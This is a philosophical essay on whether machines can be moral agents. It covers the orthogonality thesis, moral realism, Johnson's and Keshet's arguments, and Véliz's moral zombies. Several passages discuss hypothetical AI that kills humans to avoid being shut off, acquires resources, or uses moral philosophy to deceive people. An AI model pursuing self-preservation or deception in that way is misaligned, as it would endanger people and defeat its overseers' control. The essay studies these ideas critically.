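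Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Believers in the danger suppose that this descendant could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They also suppose that it couldn't realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it could realise the first two things but not the others.

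Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine could consider any of these thoughts, but its only standard for judging whether another goal is better comes from its present goal. A paperclip maximiser will evaluate the option of protecting ecosystems instead by how many paperclips would result, so it will nearly always keep its present goal.

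Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal instead, and offers a heap of paperclips the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise if it agrees. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal will leave more paperclips in existence. Similarly, the delivery program would adopt avoiding injuries as a goal if doing so somehow made deliveries quicker.

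This shows that being able to reflect does not guarantee a moral result. The argument also depends on the machine having a single final goal by which it judges everything else. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that if it could, then maximising paperclips was never really its final goal. He admits this is a little circular, because the two sides disagree partly about whether a machine can have such a fixed goal.

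Human beings seldom have a final goal that they cannot revise. A man whose parents raised him to count grains of sand might give it up because he got bored, fell in love, or was asked by a friend what it was for. His other concerns give him grounds to criticise the counting. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives such as hunger, which we do not revise, but hunger strikers show that people can at least overrule them. Dung also suggests, more plausibly, that in many AI systems training fixes the goals by a process separate from the system's own reasoning, which may not be true of people.

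A machine with many competing concerns might therefore change its goals much as the sand-counter does. But unless one of those concerns already resembled a moral one, the machine would only exchange one amoral goal for another. Müller and Cannon expect that badly designed machines could do great damage even without general intelligence. The delivery program, for example, needs only instrumental intelligence to run someone over.

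### Would moral facts make a difference?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay by a moral realist, argues that a machine clever enough to take over the world would have to know calculus, and that if it could work out mathematical facts, it could work out moral ones too. On this view, a fully rational machine would then act on them.

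The essay borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a pinprick next Wednesday. The essay concludes from this example that some goals are irrational, and infers that a rational enough machine would drop them. Bostrom uses the same man to argue the opposite. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

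Moral facts would make every superintelligence moral only if such facts exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them makes it act accordingly. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not think anyone can rule it out. Many specialists in the foundations of ethics accept parts of it. In the 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment brings motivation with it. Dung adds that realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists, so fewer philosophers will hold the whole combination than these figures suggest.

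Dung argues that even the strictest internalism would not help. If a superintelligence said "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist would say that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that description would not stop the machine. Nor does being unable to make a sincere moral judgment need to count against its being a superintelligence, because on the internalist's account what it lacks is the motivation, which no amount of skill at planning supplies.

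The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds it odd that a machine could master moral philosophy to deceive people but never use it to question its own goal. "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial," he writes. This seems reasonable, since he grants the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it and asks for further evidence about the machines people are likely to build.

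Someone could also doubt that machines will be sand-counters or paperclip maximisers without expecting them to be moral. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that machines that compete and improve themselves will tend to lose such narrow goals, because rivals that value intelligence for its own sake will beat them. It adds that this gives no assurance of kindness to humans. A machine whose only goal was to become more intelligent would be no better for the pedestrian than one whose only goal was to save minutes.

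### What machines inherit from human writing

The argument so far applies to machines that learn nothing from human history, such as a chess program that learns by playing against itself. Language models, however, learn by predicting text that people wrote, which is full of praise, blame, excuses, apologies and arguments about what is fair.

Bostrom acknowledged in 2012 that a digital copy of someone's brain might inherit that person's motives. A language model is not such a copy, but it is much less alien than his hypothetical AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand. A reader commenting on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argued that intelligence and goals are not strictly independent in GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, because human text has influenced it so heavily. The reader added that Bostrom's thesis denies only that such a link is guaranteed.

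Heylighen goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) and says that the thesis does not apply to language models at all. On this account, values began with the need of living things to keep themselves alive. An animal that dislikes bitter berries, for example, spits them out before they can poison it. Language models have no such need and no goals of their own, but they absorb human values from text along with human knowledge. They also depend on those values, because an intelligence with no sense of what matters would have too many possibilities to consider. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly reports the view that language models' moral understanding makes them less likely to exploit a badly worded request. If the delivery company had asked a language model for the quickest route, the model might well have discarded the 10-minute plan, because hardly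 anyone who asks for a quick delivery wants a pedestrian to be hit.

People have written fraudulent letters and propaganda as well as sermons, and a system that predicts text well must be able to continue any of them. Learning from text can therefore give a machine a detailed understanding of moral considerations without determining how much they will influence its actions. Myers and Everett note growing evidence that more capable models agree better with human moral intuitions, but attribute this largely to developers' safety training.

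How far machines are amoral "by default" then depends on what "default" means. If it means a mind picked at random from all possible minds, the default is almost certainly amoral, because very few possible goals concern anybody's welfare, but nobody builds machines that way. If it means whatever happens when developers make no special effort, the delivery program is amoral by default, while a language model would already have absorbed a good deal of morality, along with much else. If it means whatever developers normally produce, they now routinely train models to behave well, so making a model that gave moral considerations no weight would take extra work.

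The conclusion that machines lack moral goals "unless someone puts them in" can still hold, but only if "someone" includes the millions of people who wrote the training text, most of whom did not know a machine would learn from it.

### Indifferent, incapable or outside morality?

A. Nobody writes that a hostile AGI would be amoral rather than immoral. If it wiped out humanity, it would be no more immoral than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

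The rest of the essay doesn't support this comparison. An asteroid has no goal and does not choose between plans, whereas the AGI in the essay pursues a goal, anticipates obstacles, and may be indifferent to ethics despite understanding it perfectly well. To show that intelligence does not make anyone good, the essay cites Josef Mengele, who experimented on prisoners at Auschwitz, the bomber Ted Kaczynski and the sex trafficker Jeffrey Epstein. We think these men were wicked rather than outside morality, and a machine that resembled them closely enough would be wicked too.

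The delivery program resembles them much less. It gives the pedestrian's injury no weight, but it may also lack any concept of injury or of why anyone would mind being injured. If so, like an infant, it is amoral because it cannot grasp moral considerations, and "indifferent" describes only how it scores plans. Dung's superintelligence, which writes excellent ethics papers, is a better example of full indifference, though a strict internalist would say that it too fails to grasp what it writes about.

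The orthogonality thesis is about agents with final goals, and the argument uses it to conclude that some of those agents would have no moral goals. This does not show that machines are outside morality altogether, as storms are. To show that, someone would have to argue that machines have no goals and do not really act. Heylighen says something close to this about language models, whose goals he says come from the user's prompt. If he is right, a language model is not an indifferent agent, because it has no goals of its own to pursue.

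## Can a machine act for reasons of its own, or is it only a tool?

If a language model gets all its goals from the user's prompt, it may be more like a hammer than like the indifferent man on the station steps. Nobody calls a hammer indifferent when it hits a thumb, because the person holding it does the hitting. Some philosophers think the same is true of the delivery program, however well it plans. On their view, it is amoral in the sense that it is not a moral agent, and only the people who make and use it can be moral or immoral.

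But the program differs from a hammer in that nobody chose the street where the robot knocked the pedestrian down, and perhaps nobody could have predicted it. Anyone who calls the program a tool therefore has to explain what acting involves and why planning a route doesn't count.

### Johnson's five conditions

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, takes five conditions from the standard philosophical account of action. Behaviour is open to moral evaluation as an action if:

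1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an "intending to act".
2. There is an outward event, such as a movement of the agent's body.
3. The internal states cause the outward event and direct it rationally at something in the world.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect is on a moral patient, whom it helps or harms.

Johnson thinks computers meet the last four conditions fairly easily. Suppose a hospital computer sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine. Changes inside the computer cause the signal, and the signal kills someone.

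Computers fail only the first condition. Johnson denies that they have mental states, but says that even if they did, they would lack the intending to act. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who both think Mary is about to do something terrible and want to stop her. Both have a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. Because their beliefs and desires are the same, Johnson attributes the difference to an intending to act that John formed freely. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, but thinks morality would make no sense without it.

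Some people reply that certain learning programs are also non-deterministic, meaning that earlier events do not settle what they will do. Johnson answers that we can't know whether this is like human freedom in the way that matters. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks unpredictability is enough for freedom, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too. But it doesn't support her conclusion that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents, because if we can't tell whether a machine has this freedom, we can't rule it out either.

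### Why a landmine is not like a storm

Johnson doesn't think machines are morally neutral. Suppose a child steps on a landmine many years after a war and is killed. The mine's designers and the soldiers who laid it are far away, and none of them meant to kill this child. But the explosion differs from a lightning strike because human intentions explain why it happened there. The designers made the mine to explode under pressure, and the soldiers chose the field.

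Johnson therefore calls artefacts "moral entities" but not moral agents. She even says they have intentionality, because their designers made them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. She thinks we should morally evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together. Brey (2014) similarly proposes calling artefacts "moral factors" instead of agents. A landmine, like a storm, deserves no blame, but its design can be morally bad, much like Moor's examples of built-in vice.

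Johnson applies the same analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them. The program learns the most efficient way into each kind of computer, so eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson thinks the analysis still applies, because the program learns in the way its designer programmed it to, and the designer and user have simply done something risky.

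This seems right about the people, who should not escape blame by releasing something they don't understand. It is less convincing as an argument that the program doesn't act, because parents who raise a child recklessly also take a risk, and the child still acts.

In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers liken computer programs to lawyers and stockbrokers, who pursue their clients' interests rather than their own. These professionals still have to exercise judgment, and clients can sue them for bad work. But a lawyer can also refuse a case on principle. In later work, Johnson and other colleagues compared a traffic light with a traffic officer, who does the same job but, unlike the light, could keep a driver waiting out of spite.

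### Do human intentions also have outside causes?

Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, objects that Johnson's argument depends on a disputed theory of free will. Johnson assumes that people sometimes make choices that earlier causes do not determine. Compatibilists believe that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. If they are right, a machine could also be free even if earlier causes determined all its behaviour.

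Tollon also thinks the word "autonomous" causes confusion. Engineers use it for a machine that operates without human control, while moral philosophers often use it for whatever makes people responsible. Suppose someone sends a military drone to the wrong location, and it flies there by itself and kills civilians. The drone is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but we would blame the person who chose the location.

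Human behaviour has outside causes, just as a machine's does. The man who shoved the woman on the steps did not choose his genes or his upbringing. So the fact that someone programmed a machine is not enough to show that it can't act for reasons of its own. Thomas Powers, who had earlier written with Johnson, came to think that future computers could be moral agents, and he compares them to children. A child gets its DNA and much of its early instruction from its parents, but we still expect it to develop reasons of its own.

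A better version of the objection is that another agent chose the machine's goals. If a hypnotist had secretly given the man on the steps an irresistible desire to shove people, we would blame the hypnotist and largely excuse the man. The engineers who told the delivery program to save minutes seem more like the hypnotist than like parents. Hakli and Mäkelä, mentioned earlier in connection with companies, raise this kind of doubt about robots.

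However, the comparison gets weaker as designers decide less. If they choose only a general method of learning and a large set of examples, they may have little idea what goals will result. The hypnotist also bypasses the man's existing ability to consider a desire and reject it. If a machine had that ability, it might reject a goal its designers gave it, as people sometimes reject what their parents taught them. Without it, the machine would be no more responsible for goals it acquired by accident than for goals it was given. The origin of the goals therefore seems to matter less than whether the machine can consider and reject them.

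### Is moral agency something we decide to grant?

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks that people decide the place of machines in morality rather than discover it. People make machines, and they also make and revise their moral systems, so they can choose which machines to build and how to treat them. Bryson defines a moral agent as something that a society holds responsible for its actions. Machines could therefore become moral agents, but she argues that we should not let them.

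Bryson mainly worries that people would use machines to avoid blame. A company could blame its software for a decision its managers made, and punishing the software would not deter anyone. She points out that children take on responsibility gradually as they grow up, whereas companies usually sell machines as finished products.

Bryson allows that a machine can take a moral *action*. To do so, it must have more than one option and be able to recognise which one society considers better and act on that. A well-trained dog can do this too. But the dog's owner is still responsible for it, and Bryson thinks a machine's owner or maker should be responsible in the same way.

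This is sensible advice about whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't tell us what machines are capable of. In 1457 the court at Savigny held a sow responsible for killing a child, which made her a moral agent by Bryson's definition. If a moral agent is instead a being that can act for moral reasons, the court was almost certainly wrong about her. A society could make the opposite mistake by denying that a machine is a moral agent when it can act for moral reasons. Bryson could reply that we should avoid building machines we could misjudge in this way, but to do that we would need to know which machines they are.

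### Moral rules and the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) give two arguments against autonomous weapons, which would choose their own targets. They wanted objections that better technology could not overcome.

*Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), an essay on their paper, summarises the first argument, which is that machines can't make moral judgments because someone would first have to reduce moral judgment to a list of rules, and nobody can.

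The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying a moral code mechanically will sometimes seem wrong, however subtle the code is. For example, you should usually return what you borrow, but not if you have borrowed a knife and its owner comes for it in a murderous rage. You could add an exception for murderous owners, but then you would need another for the owner who is a surgeon with a patient waiting, and so on. Jonathan Dancy goes further, arguing that moral judgment does not rely on general principles at all.

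Even if McDowell and Dancy are right, the argument has trouble with machines that learn from examples. The essay made this objection in 2015, and language models have made it much stronger. A language model can advise against returning a knife to a furious owner without anyone having written a rule about knives. The model does run on step-by-step calculations, but these follow rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and McDowell was writing about moral rules. Similarly, human brains presumably follow the laws of physics, but that doesn't mean anyone has reduced kindness to a set of rules.

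Learning from examples therefore removes this obstacle to moral competence, but people still have to test whether a system judges unfamiliar cases well.

The second argument is that a weapon could make excellent decisions without making them for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who follows the laws of war but is unmoved by moral considerations. Many people would still be uneasy about sending him to fight.

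The essay tests this by comparing an imagined human soldier with an imagined machine. The soldier has sound moral judgment but is slow and attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. The machine can't use moral reasons but attacks the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. In 100 attacks, the machine would make 15 fewer mistakes. It would be hard to tell the people spared that we should have sent the soldier because he had better reasons.

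Purves and colleagues accept that benefits like this could outweigh their objection. They consider a landmine that can tell combatants from civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose whom to kill, and would do so without the right reasons. But they grant that it would be better in one respect, because it would spare civilians.

The comparison with the sociopath also has a weakness. His indifference is disturbing because he is a person who ought to care. Nobody expects a rifle to have the right reasons, so if an autonomous weapon is only a very complicated rifle, it isn't defective for lacking them. The relevant reasons may belong to the commanders who deploy it. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers this possibility but denies that it is a reason to prefer human troops, even ideal ones.

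### How a language model picks its next word

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not morally responsible because they cannot make commitments. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend is committed to a course of action, and the friend can demand that they answer for it, whereas someone who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure is not committed to anything. Keshet thinks that making a commitment requires mental states that mean something to the agent, and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own. Together these make up the kind of free will that responsibility needs. Keshet doesn't require choices to be uncaused, so Tollon's objection to Johnson does not apply.

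Keshet's evidence that language models lack these things comes largely from how they produce text. A model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Picking at random according to the probabilities is called sampling.

Suppose the text so far is "I promised to come, so I". The table shows invented probabilities for four possible next words and how two common settings would change them.

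| Next word | Model's probability | Low temperature (0.5) | High temperature (2) | Top two words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| will | 50% | 68% | 38% | 62.5% |
| must | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37.5% |
| should | 15% | 6% | 21% | 0% |
| won't | 5% | 1% | 12% | 0% |

A low "temperature" makes the most likely words even more likely to be chosen, and a high one gives the others a better chance. With the model's original probabilities, about one run in 20 would continue with "won't". Keshet points out that this different result comes from chance, as in a lottery, and not from the model changing its mind, and randomness does not make anyone the author of an action.

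This is right, but it doesn't show that models never choose. Developers can set the software to always pick the most likely word, which removes the randomness without making the model any more or less of an agent. People can also use chance to carry out a choice. If a woman decides that either of two restaurants would do and tosses a coin, she has still chosen to eat at one of them.

If anything in a language model responds to reasons, it must be the calculation of the probabilities. If the text had begun "A man with a knife made me promise to come, so I", the probability of "won't" would presumably go up. That change is not random, and it depends on coercion, which does affect whether one should keep a promise. Keshet would call this a statistical pattern learned from human writing. It may be, but the randomness of the final pick doesn't show that it is.

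Keshet also says that models learn only by predicting the next word of existing text, and that sampling plays no part in training. This describes the first stage of training, but developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model samples whole answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model is then no longer learning only to imitate what people wrote, though this doesn't give it commitments.

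So-called reasoning models write out intermediate steps or compare several solutions before answering. Keshet argues that they still don't deliberate, because they produce the steps in the same way as any other text. A similar argument would show that people don't deliberate either, since careful thought and idle daydreaming both consist of activity in neurons. Powers makes the related point that a brain scan might explain why a man is behaving strangely but would not give his reasons, which we describe by talking about his beliefs and plans. So finding only numbers inside a model doesn't prove that it has no reasons, or that it has any.

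### Meaning for the machine or only for us

More fundamentally, Keshet claims that nothing means anything to a language model. He relies on a distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality. If you see a dog in a yard and think "There is a dog in the yard", your thought has intrinsic intentionality because it is about the dog and means something to you whether or not anyone else interprets it. A thermometer's intentionality is derived, since its reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the temperature is actually 15°C, the thermometer is faulty, but it isn't mistaken in the way you would be if there were no dog.

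Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. He cites the philosopher John Searle, who argued that shuffling symbols according to rules is not enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could get meaning if they were connected only to other symbols. Learning a language from text alone would be like trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Many models now also process images and sound, but Keshet replies that they still rely too heavily on text and often describe things that aren't there. But engineers can reduce these faults, so these faults are a poor basis for a permanent difference between machines and people.

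The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected this sharp distinction. He described an "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. For Dennett, if this method predicts the program's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, there is no further question of whether the program *really* has beliefs. List's argument that companies are agents is similar.

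Keshet replies that the intentional stance helps us predict a system but doesn't show what the system is. Dennett would say that our own beliefs are no different, so Keshet needs an independent way to tell when a state means something to the system itself. The difference between being mistaken and being faulty doesn't provide one. When a language model gives the wrong date for a battle and corrects it after a user objects, calling it mistaken seems at least as natural as calling it faulty.

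Keshet's argument against functionalists runs into a similar difficulty. Functionalists think a state counts as a belief because of what causes it and what it causes. Keshet objects that having the same inputs and outputs as a person is not enough. But functionalists also care about what happens in between, and a system organised internally like a person would meet their standard. Keshet replies that such a system might still lack intrinsic meaning, which is the point in dispute.

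Even if Dennett is right, a machine that counts as an agent under the intentional stance is not necessarily a moral agent. A chess program, for example, could have beliefs about the game without having any about right and wrong.

Powers goes further than Dennett and tries to show that a computer's internal states could really be its own reasons. He asks what evidence we could have that these states are *not* meaningful to the computer, given that we can't observe other people's reasons directly either. But other people have brains like ours and learned to talk about their reasons much as we did, and we can't say the same of a computer. The lack of evidence on either side supports uncertainty rather than Powers's optimism.

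Powers also sets a low bar for moral agency. He defines a moral agent as anything that acts for its own reasons and thereby harms or benefits a moral patient, so a wolf that kills an elk would qualify. He expects future computers to go further and recognise that other beings matter, but this is the claim that most needs an argument.

Keshet sometimes says that a responsible agent needs a first-person perspective. If he means that it must be conscious, his case depends on whether moral agency requires feeling or experience, not on how language models generate text.

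### Can a language model make a promise?

Keshet gives the example of a model that writes that people ought to keep their promises and later writes a justification for breaking one. He says the model cannot reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports some evidence that models' moral answers can be inconsistent from case to case and that the values they express can depend heavily on the wording of the question.

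The overview treats these failures as evidence against robust moral competence, which seems fair, but they are weaker evidence that models have no commitments. A man who lectures his friends on punctuality but always arrives late is also inconsistent, and we call him a hypocrite because we think he is bound by what he says. A machine could also give perfectly consistent moral advice without being committed to any of it.

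Compatibilists have a different reply to Keshet. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that responsible agents act from a mechanism that responds to reasons. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that current models already respond to reasons to some extent, since they could not handle demanding conversations without tracking what users want. It then asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own.

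The first step is plausible, but the second doesn't follow. A waiter can work out that a customer wants soup without wanting any himself. He has his own reasons for bringing it, such as keeping his job, but these don't come from understanding the customer.

*Against Coercion* also holds that weak reasons-responsiveness is enough. This standard requires that, in at least one possible situation, the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. The delivery program with a 60-minute penalty for injuries seems to pass, because it takes the safe route when an injury is certain. Most people would say that it only adds up minutes and doesn't *recognise* the injury as a reason. Keshet says much the same about language models, so the disagreement is about what recognising a reason involves. Semler's tests of moral understanding, such as explaining why an act is wrong,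 would be more useful here than the weak standard.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that commitments depend on social practices in which people keep track of what others have said and hold them to it. A man who says "I promise" with his fingers crossed has still made a promise, whatever he was thinking. So we may learn more about whether a model can make promises by asking who can hold it to them than by looking for meaning inside it.

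Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a passenger a refund that never arrives. She will complain to the airline, because the chatbot has no money and may have no record of the conversation. It can't keep the promise or make amends for breaking it. A developer could remove some of these obstacles by giving a chatbot a permanent memory and even a bank account, but the passenger might still doubt that there was any point in being angry with it.

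Keshet concludes that designers, users and institutions remain responsible for what language models do. An airline has no first-person perspective, but Keshet could use Semler's point that a company's staff supply what it lacks. The airline could then be a responsible agent, and its chatbot could be part of that agent without being one itself. Johnson makes a similar point about artefacts and the people who use them.

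## Must a moral agent be able to feel?

The airline passenger may see no point in being angry with the chatbot because she assumes that it feels nothing and so won't be ashamed of having misled her. Some philosophers think a machine that feels nothing can't be a moral agent because it can't grasp moral considerations, and they call it amoral for that reason. An infant is amoral in the same sense but will grow out of it, which they think a machine would not do merely by becoming more intelligent.

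Some people think a moral agent must have phenomenal consciousness, and others think it must also be sentient. A machine that saw colours and heard music but never liked or minded any of it would be conscious but not sentient. Véliz argues that a moral agent must be sentient, because she thinks pleasure, pain and emotion matter most for moral agency. Semler argues that a moral agent doesn't need phenomenal consciousness. If Semler is right, it doesn't need sentience either, since nothing can feel pain without being conscious.

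The philosopher Ned Block called information access-conscious if a creature's memory and reasoning can use it. A driver who brakes at a red light has access to the fact that the light is red, whatever seeing red is like for her. Neither requirement is about this kind of consciousness, though Semler accepts that moral agents need it. Neil Levy, who wrote about psychopaths and blame, thinks it is the only kind of consciousness that matters for moral responsibility. In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva draws on Strawson's ideas about resentment to argue that a responsible agent must also have the capacity for phenomenal consciousness.

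### Pride, shame and knowing right from wrong

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), the philosopher Kenneth Himma starts from accountability, which he thinks requires two capacities. The first is the capacity to choose one's acts freely, which means at least directly causing one's own behaviour. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man has not freely chosen what he then does.

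An accountable being must also know right from wrong, which Himma divides into four abilities. The being must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". It must grasp basic principles, such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must be able to spot the facts that make a principle relevant, such as a loaded gun pointing at someone's head. Finally, it must be able to apply the principle correctly in clear cases, for example by recognising that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

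Himma admits that this list doesn't mention consciousness. But he argues that accountability requires deliberation and understanding, and that only a conscious being is capable of them. He therefore thinks that whether a computer could be a moral agent depends on whether it could be conscious.

But a program could apparently have the four abilities on the list. It could sort acts into permissible and wrong, and apply the rule against murder to arson with someone inside the house. Himma can say that the program would not *understand* the rule, but then he needs to explain what understanding involves beyond those abilities.

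Himma also argues that praise and punishment make sense only as responses to a being that can feel things like pride and shame. This explains why telling off a chatbot seems silly. But blame can be deserved even when it can't have any effect, as when people blame dead tyrants, who can no longer feel shame. Himma could reply that the tyrants were once able to feel it. Semler distinguishes more clearly between whether praise is appropriate and whether it is deserved. If we praise people partly to make them happy, such praise would be out of place for an agent that can't be happy, but the agent might still have done something praiseworthy.

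### Must a moral agent be alive?

The philosopher Steve Torrance described a more demanding position in *A Robust View of Machine Ethics* and developed it as the "organic view" in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*. On this view, only organisms can feel, only beings that feel can be moral patients (beings that can be wronged), and only moral patients can be moral agents. A machine that isn't a moral patient therefore can't do wrong. An organism made in a laboratory might qualify, because the view depends on how a being works, not where it came from.

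Living things, even bacteria, keep themselves alive by taking in what they need and maintaining the boundary between themselves and their surroundings. Torrance draws on biologists and philosophers who think this activity gives an organism purposes of its own. A computer has no such stake in its own survival. People assemble, power and repair it, and they are the ones who care what happens to it.

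Torrance also thinks that feeling contributes to moral decisions. On this account, when people decide what to do, they reason partly by identifying with what others would go through. Torrance thinks a machine that has never felt anything would lack this "empathic rationality" and could only calculate, even if it could recognise when others are suffering and predict how its actions will affect them.

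Torrance also describes a case that is awkward for his view. A ski resort lets a computer system decide each day whether a run is safe enough to open. We might hold the system accountable for a bad decision, but we would never hold a faulty cable car accountable, even though neither has interests of its own. He suggests that we may take this attitude for practical reasons without believing that the system is really a moral agent. He also says that the organic view might be wrong.

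Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, disputes the link Torrance draws between self-maintenance and feeling. Plants and single-celled organisms maintain themselves, but hardly anyone believes they have feelings, so self-maintenance can't be sufficient for feeling. Tollon also finds no argument that it is necessary, so Torrance hasn't ruled out feeling in a machine that people programmed.

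Tollon also objects that Torrance never clearly defines sentience, which leaves people to rely on intuition. Fish use tools, cooperate and make up after conflicts, but they have no facial expressions we recognise and we can't hear them cry out, so we rarely credit them with much feeling. We might misjudge machines in the same way.

We also could not check our guesses. Tollon compares us to contestants on the British television show *Would I Lie to You?*, who must decide whether an opponent's story is true. The opponent reveals the answer at the end of each round, but nobody ever reveals who really feels, and a brain scanner shows only blood flow.

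The point about plants seriously weakens the link between life and feeling. The other objections are about how we could know whether something feels, and a requirement can be correct even if we can't tell who meets it. A jury can't observe a defendant's intentions, but whether he meant to kill still matters. Tollon could answer that the defendant's actions at least give the jury some evidence, whereas a machine without feelings might behave exactly like one that had them.

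### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is a creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Philosophers usually use the example to argue that consciousness is something more than the physical body.

Véliz imagines moral zombies, which give to charity and protect vulnerable people, and sometimes insult or betray each other, but feel neither guilt nor sympathy. She grants that we can imagine such creatures and that they would do good and harm, but she denies that we can coherently imagine them as moral agents. Doing harm is not enough to make something a moral agent, since hurricanes do harm too. She thinks today's algorithms are not moral agents either. They resemble zombies in some respects, because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail, and there is no good evidence that they feel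 anything.

Her argument has three steps:

1. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything.
2. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
3. A being that cannot act for moral reasons is not a moral agent.

The last step follows from what most people in this debate mean by a moral agent. The middle step is plausible if, as Véliz says, a moral agent's reasons are things that matter to it. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that valuing requires feeling.

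Véliz supports this claim partly by describing how people make decisions. We remember what pain is like and flinch when we consider doing something that would injure somebody, and we look forward to making a friend happy. She calls this an "internal moral lab". She follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally. For a machine without feelings, a value could only be an item on a list with a numerical weight, like the 60-minute penalty for injuries in the delivery program.

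Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. Véliz says the woman's aching arms are not a *reason* for the robot, which is only following an instruction. It doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them. Véliz also describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by looking for people in poor districts who click on payday loan advertisements. An algorithm can't decide that this work is shameful and look for something more ethical to do.

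The colleges example shows that these algorithms can't question their goals, but not that they would need feelings to do so. A more capable system might question its goals without feeling anything.

Véliz argues that an agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, but need not have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour.

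Moor's scale of ethical machines separates explicit ethical agents from full ethical agents, which are also conscious. Véliz thinks the two are one category, because nothing without sentience will be able to identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them.

This is hard to reconcile with her own thought experiment. A moral zombie behaves just as we do, so it must notice ethical problems and deal with them as well as we do. If "respond adequately" describes behaviour, the zombie is an explicit ethical agent without feelings, and Moor's two categories are distinct. Véliz could say that an adequate response must come from the right reasons, but then she would no longer be predicting what unfeeling machines can't do, and her case for merging the two categories would rest entirely on her argument about valuing.

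### What if the machine acts just like a moral agent?

A functionalist about morality would say that acting like a moral agent is all it takes to be one. Véliz doubts that anyone will ever build a machine that does so in every case. A programmer might try to prevent suffering by programming a machine not to make people cry, but then it wouldn't vaccinate children. This is McDowell's argument about moral rules again, and machines that learn from examples are again a problem for it. It also doesn't apply to the zombie, which by definition gets these cases right as often as we do.

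Véliz gives more weight to the practical reply that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame, and we will gain nothing in return. Locking a robot in a cell would not punish it, because it doesn't value its freedom. Bryson shares the worry about misplaced blame, and it is a good reason to be careful. But the harm of believing that algorithms are moral agents doesn't show that they aren't. List's point about companies is also relevant, since holding an organisation responsible need not excuse the people inside it.

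Another objection is that advanced machines will have drives. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources because this would help it achieve its goals. If such drives are a kind of motivation, moral motivation might be only a small step away. Véliz thinks the word "drives" is misleading. Hunger is a drive because we feel it pulling at us, she argues, whereas people who speak of a program's drives are only describing what its makers designed it to do. She adds that an agent can respond to reasons by changing course only if it feels their pull. Anyone who believes that moral agents need not feel will reject that premise.

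Today's algorithms may also fail to be moral agents because they aren't intelligent enough. A chess program, for example, lacks the skills to take up charity work. Véliz answers that a program that objected to chess as a waste of time, and could depart from its programming, could at least switch itself off in protest. She also appeals to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent without being moved by morality. These are good reasons to think that intelligence is not enough for moral agency, but they don't show that feeling is what's missing, since psychopaths do feel pain. Véliz replies that sentience is necessary but not sufficient.

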